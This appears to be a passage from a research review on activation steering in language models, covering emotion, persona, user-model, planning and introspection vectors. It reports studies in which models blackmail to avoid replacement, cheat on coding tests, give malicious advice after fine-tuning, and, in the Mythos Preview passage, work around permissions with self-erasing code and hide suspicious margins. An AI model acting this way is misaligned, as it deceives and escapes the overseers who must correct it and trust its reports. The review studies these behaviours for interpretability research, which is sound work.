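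Others have steered open models, mostly to change the emotional tone of their text. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steered a model along an axis from joy to anger, and three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that the tone had changed as intended. The text stayed fluent when steered toward joy but became garbled swearing when steered toward anger. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the expected effect in all nine models tested, which had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. But its measure of the effect is how much the target emotion's activation rose, and adding a vector to the activations can raise that measure by itself. The rise ranged from 17 to 7,591, largely because the models' activations are spread out differently in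 space.

The closest parallels for behaviour concern pain and welfare. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) lists an experiment by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg in which a "pain" vector raised the rate of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%. In another, by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, moving a model along a "welfare" axis simultaneously changed its confidence, how often it backtracked and how often it refused harmless requests.

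Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, offer a more deflationary explanation of such effects. They found axes for valence and arousal in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Steering Llama along the valence axis while it answered neutral prompts moved the pleasantness of its text by about 0.75 points in either direction, on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often the models refused requests and, in Llama, how often it agreed with the user's opinions. According to Sun and colleagues, this happens because a few words determine which way a reply goes. Refusals tend to begin with words like "I can't" and compliant replies with words like "Here", and the two sets of words lie in different parts of the valence-arousal space. Steering therefore makes one kind of opening more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from it.

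Sun and colleagues tested this by freezing the logits of 21 such words at the values they had at the start of the reply. Refusals became much rarer, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. But with the words frozen, the steered model still refused more often than the unsteered one, and the frozen values already included the steering's effect on the start of the reply. The test shows that refusals depend on these words, but it is weaker evidence that steering works through them. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute.

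This kind of explanation works best when the first word determines the outcome. It is harder to apply to the Claude coding tasks, where the steered and unsteered models began with the same correct solution, failed the same test, and only then diverged. A later choice of words, such as whether the model wrote "maybe I can use a formula", could still have caused the difference. Testing this would require holding those words fixed.

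Sun and colleagues also ran an easy version of the *specificity test* and found that none of nine random directions had much effect on refusals or agreement. This is odd because some of the nine lay in the same plane as valence and arousal, and a mixture of two effective directions should have some effect. Sofroniew and colleagues mainly compared emotions with one another. This is in some ways a better control than a random vector, since "sad" and "desperate" are both real features of stories, yet had opposite effects on blackmail. But neither comparison included something that resembles desperation but that nobody feels, which would be the counterpart of the photograph in Sahin and colleagues' experiments.

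### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the emotion vectors may represent situations rather than emotions. A chess program with one legal move left, for example, is in a situation with no alternatives but isn't desperate. On this view, the model represents how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and it continues the text as texts about such situations usually continue. Because people describe having few options in the language of desperation, a "desperate" vector made from stories will partly line up with the model's representation of having few options. Steering with it would then change behaviour indirectly, through this overlap, and would miss anything about the situation that has no emotional name.

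Peiris draws most of the evidence from the Mythos Preview system card. In one set of experiments, vectors for positive emotions made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while those for negative emotions made it stop and think. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Elsewhere in the card, however, desperation, a negative emotion, rises before the model cheats. Peiris thinks situations explain these results more simply, because paranoia and perfectionism both belong to situations that call for care, while desperation belongs to situations with no good way out.

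I don't think the conflict is much of a problem for the emotional reading. Fear and desperation are both unpleasant, but fear makes people cautious and desperation makes them reckless. The results count only against the idea that an emotion's effects depend entirely on how pleasant it is, which the Claude blackmail results had already made unlikely. Peiris replies that if each emotion can have its own effects, the emotional reading becomes hard to falsify. That is a fair objection to explanations made up after seeing the results, but researchers could avoid it by writing down beforehand what each vector should do.

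Peiris also discusses a proof that the model couldn't complete. The "desperate" reading rose while the model tried, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, rose briefly when it doubted the trick, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented the result. Because the proof was wrong, Peiris considers the "satisfied" reading anomalous if it tracks an emotion but natural if it tracks the situation of presenting finished work. But people often feel satisfied with wrong proofs, because an emotion depends on how things seem to the person who has it. A student who believed the trick had worked would probably follow about the same trajectory.

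Peiris also points out that the model's text stayed composed when it cheated while steered toward "desperate", and argues that real desperation should show in the text. I think this is the weakest of the arguments, since desperate people often hide their desperation. Later in the same paper, Peiris says the steering changed the model's tone but not what it did. Sofroniew and colleagues found the reverse.

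The Tylenol prompts better support the situational interpretation, because the "terrified" reading rose although the only person in the text felt wonderful. The way the vectors were made counts against it. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so subtracting the average over all emotions should remove most of the topic's own effect. In one of the "calm" stories, for example, a man learns that his colleagues have cancelled his surprise party, and he goes back to work with his shoulders loose. But the control is incomplete, because the circumstances in the stories also vary with the emotion. The men in the "desperate" examples have lost jobs, wives and phone service, whatever the topic was.

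Sofroniew and colleagues checked for the crudest form of the problem, that the vectors contain events from the stories, by asking the model "What just happened?" while steering it with each vector. If the vectors contained such events, the model should have described some. With all 12 vectors they tried, it responded that it had no context, sometimes in a tone that matched the emotion. This rules out events from the stories, but not something as abstract as "few options left", which a model could represent without having an event to describe.

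Peiris proposes reading the emotion vectors during two episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it worked around its permissions with code that erased itself, and in the other it widened a margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The system card describes these episodes using features such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion", which a separate network extracted from the activations without emotional labels. If the emotion readings stayed flat while these features were active, Peiris would conclude that the important structure lies outside the emotion vectors.

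That would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to detect misbehaviour by monitoring emotions, but it wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents. Sofroniew and colleagues already accept that emotions are one of many causes of such behaviour. A more direct test would vary the emotion while keeping the situation the same. Two tenants could get the same eviction notice, with the same savings and nowhere to go, and one could panic while the other stays calm. If the vector represents emotion, its reading should be high only for the tenant who panics. If it represents the situation, the reading should be the same for both tenants, and also high for the chess program.

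The situational reading doesn't necessarily count against C2. A representation of the situation as Alex sees it, for example as having only one way out, is still an inferred agent state, though closer to a belief than to a feeling. The reading would count against C2 only if the vector represented danger or difficulty itself, whether or not anyone noticed it.

### Ordinary strengths and other beliefs

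The size of the push matters in the *natural-use test*. Among the 64 activities, the highest "blissful" reading was 0.038 and the highest "hostile" reading was 0.029. If these are cosines, as most of the study's readings are, a push of 0.5 adds more than ten times what any of the activities produced without one. The push of 0.05 in the blackmail scenario is much closer to the natural range, but the researchers applied it throughout the scenario, while a natural reading rises and falls from word to word.

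The *combination test* is whether the effect of an emotion depends on what the agent believes and wants. There are signs that it does. Pushing the model towards desperation produced a threat when Alex had a secret to use, a shortcut when the model had a test to pass, and a plea to be allowed to go to a sick son when the prompt was a plain greeting. But these situations differ in more than the agent's beliefs and wants, and nobody has kept the scenario fixed and changed one belief. If Alex had read that Kyle no longer had any say over the replacement, threatening him would be pointless, so a desperate Alex should instead write to whoever had taken over.

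It is also unclear how much of the original 22% is due to desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each, and the versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the reply began, but six prompts can differ in many other ways. Steering away from "desperate" brought the rate to zero, but so did steering towards "calm", and a push of −0.05 may go beyond removing desperation and induce something like its opposite. Ablating the "desperate" component and counting how often Alex still blackmails Kyle would be more informative.

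## Traits of the writer, the assistant and the user

A *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as recklessness, honesty or skill at a game. A desperate character may be calm a page later, but a reckless one is usually still reckless at the end of the book. Traits show in different ways in different circumstances, so a reckless man might overtake on bends, lend money to strangers and admit to his friends that he takes too many risks. If a vector makes a character sound reckless in only one kind of scene, it is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the trait. A vector for recklessness should also change what the character does in other kinds of scene, and perhaps what he says about himself.

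### A chess player's skill

Somebody has to judge traits in prose, whereas the result of a chess game is a matter of fact. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Andreas's argument for C1, applied to chess, is that a model that estimates the players' strength should predict better because strong players choose different moves from weak ones.

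A probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, so some of the accuracy did not come from the model's training. Karvonen then made a skill vector by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 games between weak players from the average in 2,000 games between strong ones. The model played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a draw counted as half a win.

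| Starting position | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Damage from steering could explain the losses, although the steered model still made legal moves over 98% of the time, but it can't easily explain the gains. Karvonen suggests that twenty random moves look like beginners' play, so the model then predicts beginners' moves. The skill probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The experiment therefore does fairly well on the *natural-use test*, because a low estimate arose without any intervention, the model played badly, and steering against the estimate recovered about half of the lost wins.

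Karvonen did not report comparing the skill vector with random vectors. The vector may also represent the overall standard of play in a game rather than a trait of one player, because online players mostly meet opponents of similar strength and the vector affected every token of the game, including the opponent's moves. Similarly, the states in Andreas's encyclopedia could have represented a topic rather than an author's belief.

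### Persona vectors

Researchers now more often study the traits of the assistant that a chatbot plays. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), automated the search for them. Their procedure needs only the name of a trait and a short description:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposite system prompts, a set of questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.
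3. A third model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't match their prompt.
4. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't.

For the trait "evil", one of the prompts in *Steering at the Source* (2026) is an instruction to adopt a mindset that "seeks to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans", and its counterpart is an instruction to be kind. *Persona Vectors* focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two small open models. Adding a trait's vector made a model's answers show more of that trait, and subtracting it made them show less.

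The vectors also predicted what fine-tuning would do to a model's character. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on many datasets and calculated

shift = (average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before) · v

where v is the persona vector. The shift correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned model showed the trait, at between 0.76 and 0.97. But shifts along the vectors for *other* traits also correlated with it, at between 0.34 and 0.86. Some datasets made a model worse in several ways at once, so a good prediction doesn't show that the vector is specific to its trait.

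An intervention during training is better evidence of a causal role. In *preventative steering*, researchers add the vector for a trait to the residual stream while the model trains on the harmful data, then remove it afterwards. They expect training to shift the weights less towards the trait because the vector already supplies it. *Persona Vectors* found that models trained this way acquired less of the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) uses the same vectors to test whether preventative steering also changes how a model handles unsafe requests.

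If these vectors represent traits, they should be related to one another as the traits are. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to 385 scales, such as cowardly to brave, in Qwen2.5-7B. Similarities between the vectors had a correlation of 0.77 with similarities between the traits in volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. Part of this agreement may come from the prompts, which named well-known characters as examples of each trait. In a comparison on 220 traits, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64. The model has evidently learned which traits people expect to find together. Geng and colleagues didn't steer with the vectors, so they didn't test whether the vectors affect the text the model generates.

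### Bad advice and bad characters

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code, and called it *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When they asked it for ten quick ways to get money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank.

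To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. It had 2.1 million features, with 64 active at any token. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most on a set of test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly influenced misbehaviour.

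Wang and colleagues chose these ten features for their effects, so the effects alone aren't surprising. The discovery was that none of the features was about cars or code. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play someone without scruples, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. They propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those of the model's many characters who would give such advice, and that the model then takes on those characters' other behaviour too.

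In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. Subtraction worked almost completely for the model trained on insecure code, but not for the one trained on bad legal information, so something else must have contributed to the second model's behaviour. OpenAI concedes that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument". The experiments used the strongest steering that kept at least 90% of answers coherent, which may do more than cancel the increase that fine-tuning had caused.

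The features cause different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. This difference modestly supports the *content test*, because a general loss of restraint would have produced similar misbehaviour whichever feature the researchers used. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature, which suggests that a misaligned model has a mixture of tendencies rather than a single evil trait.

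The toxic persona feature could also reveal a change before the model's answers did. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become less active in misaligned models. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought misbehaviour below 1% in all the misaligned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour did little harm when subtracted from the original GPT-4o, and subtracting the assistant feature made its answers whimsical and abstract. A model can apparently stop sounding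 like the assistant without becoming malicious, so the features for these two traits aren't opposite ends of one scale.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made it misbehave in up to 62% of its answers. They also searched a million web pages for the text most closely associated with the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Andreas's idea that models learn about agents from what people have written, although a feature learned from such stories might represent the genre as much as the villain's character.

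### How far the assistant is from itself

The features above concern particular kinds of character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked how the assistant differs from all the other characters a model can play. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The Assistant Axis is then

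axis = average activation as the default assistant − average over the roles

The roles differed mainly along a direction from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant was close to one end. This result does not depend on the calculation above.

When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo, and when they steered it further, its replies became mystical. Steering the models toward the assistant persona made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

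The axis existed in some form before the models were trained to be assistants. Steering two base models towards the assistant end made them complete "My job is to" with helpful human professions such as therapist and consultant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that persona vectors form during pretraining and change most early on.

A model's distance from the assistant doesn't show which character it has taken on, so it isn't a trait in the ordinary sense. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. The model's position on the axis also isn't very stable, and it depends more on the latest message than a person's character normally does. In long conversations about coding, the model stayed near the assistant end, but it drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed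 it about its own nature. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, though some of this may reflect the conversation as a whole, because successive messages resemble one another.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used a gentler intervention than constant steering, which they call *activation capping*:

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

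Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest value allowed along it. If τ is 5 and an activation reaches 7 along the axis, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the activation reaches only 2, the formula adds 3v to bring it up to 5. The researchers set τ close to the value of a typical assistant reply. In two of the models, this cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This is better evidence about how the models naturally use the axis than a push many times larger than anything they produce unprompted, because capping changes only activations that fall below τ and returns them to the ordinary range.

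### The same preference in different characters

A character's likes and dislikes are also lasting, and they correspond to the desires in Andreas's model. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B thousands of pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair it chose to do. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. They call the probe's direction the "preference vector".

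Steering added the vector at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Across the range of strengths tested, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. The largest change was only 6% of the activation's usual length, and a random vector of the same size had no effect.

A vector for harmlessness or ease would probably do the same if the assistant likes harmless or easy tasks. To test this, the researchers told the model to play an evil character. The probe had scored benign tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones for the assistant, but it scored harmful tasks 1.15 points higher for the evil character. A comparison probe trained on another model's encoding of the same text still scored benign tasks higher. The vector therefore seems to represent whether a task is good by the character's standards, rather than a property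 of the task itself.

The same vector also controlled the choices of six other characters, although the probe was trained only on the assistant's choices. On average, the probability of the favoured task went from about 5% to 95%. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector seemed to make the evil character more evil, but it didn't measurably change how evil the assistant was. This bears on the *combination test* because the same intervention had different effects depending on which character the model was playing. A vector that only promoted malicious words would have affected both characters.

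The vector may represent obedience to the prompt, in which case adding it to the evil character would make the model follow its instructions more fully. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make a character choose a task its prompt tells it to dislike. The transfer was also imperfect, so some of what represents preferences is specific to each character. The probe's scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the evil character's own preferences, though the assistant's preferences did worse, at −0.15.

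### What the model thinks of the user

A chatbot can also infer traits of the person it is talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built an interface that showed users LLaMa2Chat-13B's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change the estimates. The estimates came from probes that the researchers trained on conversations language models had written in the role of different users.

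The researchers made two kinds of probe. *Reading probes* used the activation after the added words "I think the age of this user is", or the same words with another attribute in place of age. *Control probes* used the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. To test the probes, they asked the model 30 questions per attribute, steered it towards opposite kinds of user, and had GPT-4 match each reply to the kind of user it was meant for.

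| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy of control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Successful steering with reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Successful steering with control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes that decoded an attribute more accurately were worse at changing the reply, which is another case where decoding accuracy did not imply causal influence.

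GPT-4 would be right half the time by guessing, so these are large effects. But GPT-4 might identify the less educated user from simpler words alone, and a vector for simple words could produce those without changing the model's representation of the user. One example is harder to explain this way. The model at first told a user that there were both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers lowered the user's apparent socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

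Changing a model's estimate of the user is different from changing its reply directly. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) deliberately does the second. It derives vectors from replies that would suit people with different preferences, and lets users move a slider from "budget" to "luxury". When a user asks where to eat dinner, the model suggests chain restaurants at the budget end and restaurants with Michelin stars at the luxury end. Lowering the model's estimate of the user's income might produce the same chain restaurants, but the two interventions should have different effects if she asks where her wealthy employer should eat. If only the estimate of her income has changed, the model should still recommend expensive restaurants, while the budget vector should push it towards cheap ones.

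Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, aimed more directly at the model's estimate. They used two frozen copies of a model. One reads a conversation, and the other sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. Between the two is a narrow channel:

u = A·h

h' = h_question + B·u

A compresses the first copy's activation h into 128 numbers, u, and B writes them into the second copy's activation. Training adjusts only A and B, so that the second copy answers as the model would after reading the conversation. An experimenter can then edit u, for instance by moving it from the average for one level of education to the average for another.

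In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random vector. They also changed 37% of its answers about attributes they weren't meant to alter. Some of these changes are reasonable, since learning that a user is a child should also change one's guess about the user's education, but they make it hard to attribute an effect to a single trait.

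Training had optimised the channel for answering such questions, so its success there is weak evidence about how the model normally writes. A more interesting result is that changing the user's apparent intentions changed whether the model refused a harmful request, although the request stayed the same. Style can't explain a refusal turning into an answer. However, much of the training data consisted of adversarial prompts, in which bad intentions and harmful requests go together, so the edit might change how harmful the request seems to the model rather than how the model represents the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) steers with directions for assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support, and similarly warns that these directions may instead capture correlated features of language.

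Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that explicitly state a fact about the user. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on real conversations, where the model has to infer the fact. We may therefore learn little about inferred traits from experiments on stated ones.

### Writing as the user

Developers also have models play the user, to test other chatbots cheaply. These simulated users tend to be too patient and cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model reflect on each of 720 conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. The topic is the same both times, so subtracting one role's average activations from the other's should leave mainly the difference in role. Unlike the dashboard, which changed whom the model was writing to, the resulting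 vector changes the role it writes in.

Adding the vector to Qwen 3.5 9B made its requests shorter and more casual. At the most responsive layer, it raised their average score for resembling a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Because this could be a change of style alone, the researchers also tested the model on a task where its writing style could not affect the result. The model read real conversations turn by turn and predicted whether the user would give up. With the vector added, it predicted that the user would give up early in 67% of conversations, up from 48%.

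But steering hardly improved the model's predictions of *when* people gave up. The model picked the right turn in 4.4% of conversations without steering, 5.9% at a moderate strength and 4.4% at the highest. If the vector had given the model a better representation of a frustrated user, the model should have responded more to the assistant's failures. Instead, steering mostly made giving up more likely throughout the conversation. In longer simulations, steering also exaggerated the behaviour that the prompt asked for, by 17.9 percentage points relative to real users, and could obscure the differences between individual users. The vector represents something like a stereotype of users rather than the traits of a particular person.

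### Saying and doing

Most of these experiments measure a trait by what a model writes about advice, hypothetical questions or itself. But a steered model might call itself a risk-taker and still act cautiously. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two psychology games in which the player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, and loses by going too far. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take particular risks.

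The researchers made steering vectors in nine ways, which fall into the four groups in the table. Each figure is the median effect divided by the spread of the effects of random directions. They counted an effect as real only if this figure exceeded 3.5.

| Source of the vector | Effect on the games | Effect on the questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risks) |
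| The model's own cautious and bold choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions of people changed the models' statements about themselves but had no real effect on their play in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Vectors from the models' own choices changed their play but not their statements about themselves. Stronger steering did not remove this difference.

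Vectors from instructions seemed to affect both, but one instruction, "Flip as many cards as possible", is also a cue to name a large number. The researchers constructed twelve directions for such shortcuts, including large quantities and answer format. Removing these directions left only 32% of the instruction vectors' effect on the games, compared with 74% for the vectors from choices.

The vectors for a model's self-description and for its play were also nearly at right angles. Each kind kept between 92% and 102% of its effect after the researchers removed everything it shared with the other. Adding a vector of each kind moved the model's self-description and its play in the same direction in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-description vector moved them in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could report more caution while taking more risks.

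The vectors from choices kept just 7% of their effect when Kocielnik and colleagues moved them from one game to the other. This is a reason to doubt that they represent the real trait while the other vectors represent only talk about it. A disposition to turn over cards that doesn't extend to balloons is closer to a habit than to a trait. People's willingness to take risks also varies from one area of life to another, but psychologists find a general component as well. Neither kind of vector provides convincing evidence of such a component in these models.

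One of the failed methods followed the recipe for persona vectors, so a method that raises a trait's score in written answers can't be assumed to change the model's choices too. This doesn't refute the work on evil or sycophancy, where the written answers are the behaviour being studied. A model that flatters a user in its answer has been sycophantic. The models tested were small, and each choice was a single prediction rather than part of a longer task. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, Sofroniew and colleagues' "desperate" vector changed how the model wrote code, even though the vector came from stories.

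For C2, the lack of transfer between the games is stronger evidence against calling the direction a trait than the mismatch between self-description and conduct, since people also misjudge their own characters. Recklessness is supposed to explain why someone acts similarly in situations that share little except risk, and a vector that works in only one game doesn't explain that. The effect of recklessness should also depend on what the agent believes. If the player is told in the prompt that the balloon can't burst, a cautious player has as much reason to keep pumping as a reckless one, so steering between caution and recklessness should stop making a difference. If the vector only promotes large numbers, the difference should remain.

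## Plans for words not yet written

An intention is about a particular outcome and exists before the action that brings it about, whereas a trait or an emotion can affect everything a character does without being about any one thing. A poet who intends to end a line with "rabbit" first has to write several other words that lead to it. If a language model does something similar, its activations should contain the plan before the line begins, and changing the plan should change the earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

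In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tried on a newer Claude, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced which internal features contributed to "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" alone, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

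The model wrote "green" at the end of a line that led up to it. A vector that only promoted the word should have made the model write it at once. *Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) describes two further results from the original work. The intervention changed the ending only when the researchers applied it at the line break, and in a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one.

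### Working back from the last word

Finding the rhyme early isn't enough to show planning. *Where's the Plan* (2026) counts a place in the model as a "causally active planning site" only if swapping in the activation from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ask for more than that. In their definition, a representation of a future word is a plan if it does two jobs:

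1. It causes the model to produce that word later (*forward planning*).
2. It causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*).

Their example of a representation that causes a later word without affecting the words before it is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" anyway.

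The simplest case of backward planning in English is the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" should follow it. The smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better, but of the five whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

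In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much better, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect where the right article was "a", which is more common and probably needs no plan.

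Planning features such as "accountant" exert much of their influence through other features, including ones that choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the planning features promote "an" directly, because they resemble it, by changing them while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. A second task addresses the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. In this task, a model has to write "there is 1 dog left" and not "there are", and it is hard to regard "is 1" as a single word. Smaller models often computed that one dog was left but still wrote "are", which shows that a model can represent a coming word without preparing for it.

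To test planning more than one word ahead, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete couplets from 985 first lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom shaped the rest of the line to suit it. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, the models adapted some of the earlier words to fit it. This ability improved with model size more slowly than the ability to produce the chosen word.

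*What's the plan* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a particular noun, such as "eye", also changed the article before it, in all 23 models tested. This seems to contradict the finding about size, but the two results are compatible if small models have the connection from noun to article and rarely use it without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen's results from boosting features in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also suggest this. The small models' ordinary mistakes therefore count against them on the *natural-use test*.

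### When the plan isn't at the line break

Jacopin tried the original rhyme intervention on four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters, with much cruder results. Any detectable effect came from intervening at the very end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word was due. When the model wrote the whole line, steering at the line break made the injected word the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later did not change. This is what we would expect from a vector that promotes a word without specifying when it should appear.

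The choice of features may explain this result. The original researchers traced features back from a finished line. Jacopin had no way to do this and searched instead for features that directly promote rhyming words. That method is good at finding features that make the model say a word immediately, but poor at finding features that represent a plan to say it later. Another of Jacopin's experiments avoids this problem by using no features. It takes two nearly identical poems whose third lines end on different rhymes and copies the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, from one to the other. If the line break held a plan for the last line's rhyme in any form, the last line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. It did so in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying.

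Jacopin calls this a boundary on the original finding, not a refutation, since the models are far smaller than Claude. The plan could also be somewhere else. *What's the plan* found that all the models it tested on couplets could be steered towards a different rhyme at the last word of the *first* line, usually in the lower layers. Only some could also be steered at the line break. But steering at the last word may only change the model's representation of the sound to be matched, much as editing "grab it" to "grab one" would. The model could then choose a rhyming word at the end of the next line without planning it. Successful steering at the line break is harder to explain this way, as is any change in the words before the rhyme.

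### Checking a word against an earlier state

People can usually tell a slip of the tongue from something they meant to say because they have some record of what they were about to say, and the slip doesn't match it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models keep and use such a record.

In Lindsey's experiment, the model reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind, but Lindsey writes a random word, such as "bread", as its reply (a *prefill*). The next message asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Normally the model correctly says it was an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation with a vector for "bread" added to the activations before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 now tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

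The vector came from the difference between the model's activations when asked to talk about bread and its average activations when asked to talk about other words, so it is roughly the state of being about to talk about bread. Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words, and measured the effect against a baseline of adding the vector for an unrelated word. Adding the right vector after the reply, on the tokens of the question, didn't produce a similar effect. He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, since a vector that overwrote the sentence with something about bread would make the reply look reasonable. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and several other Claude models showed it weakly.

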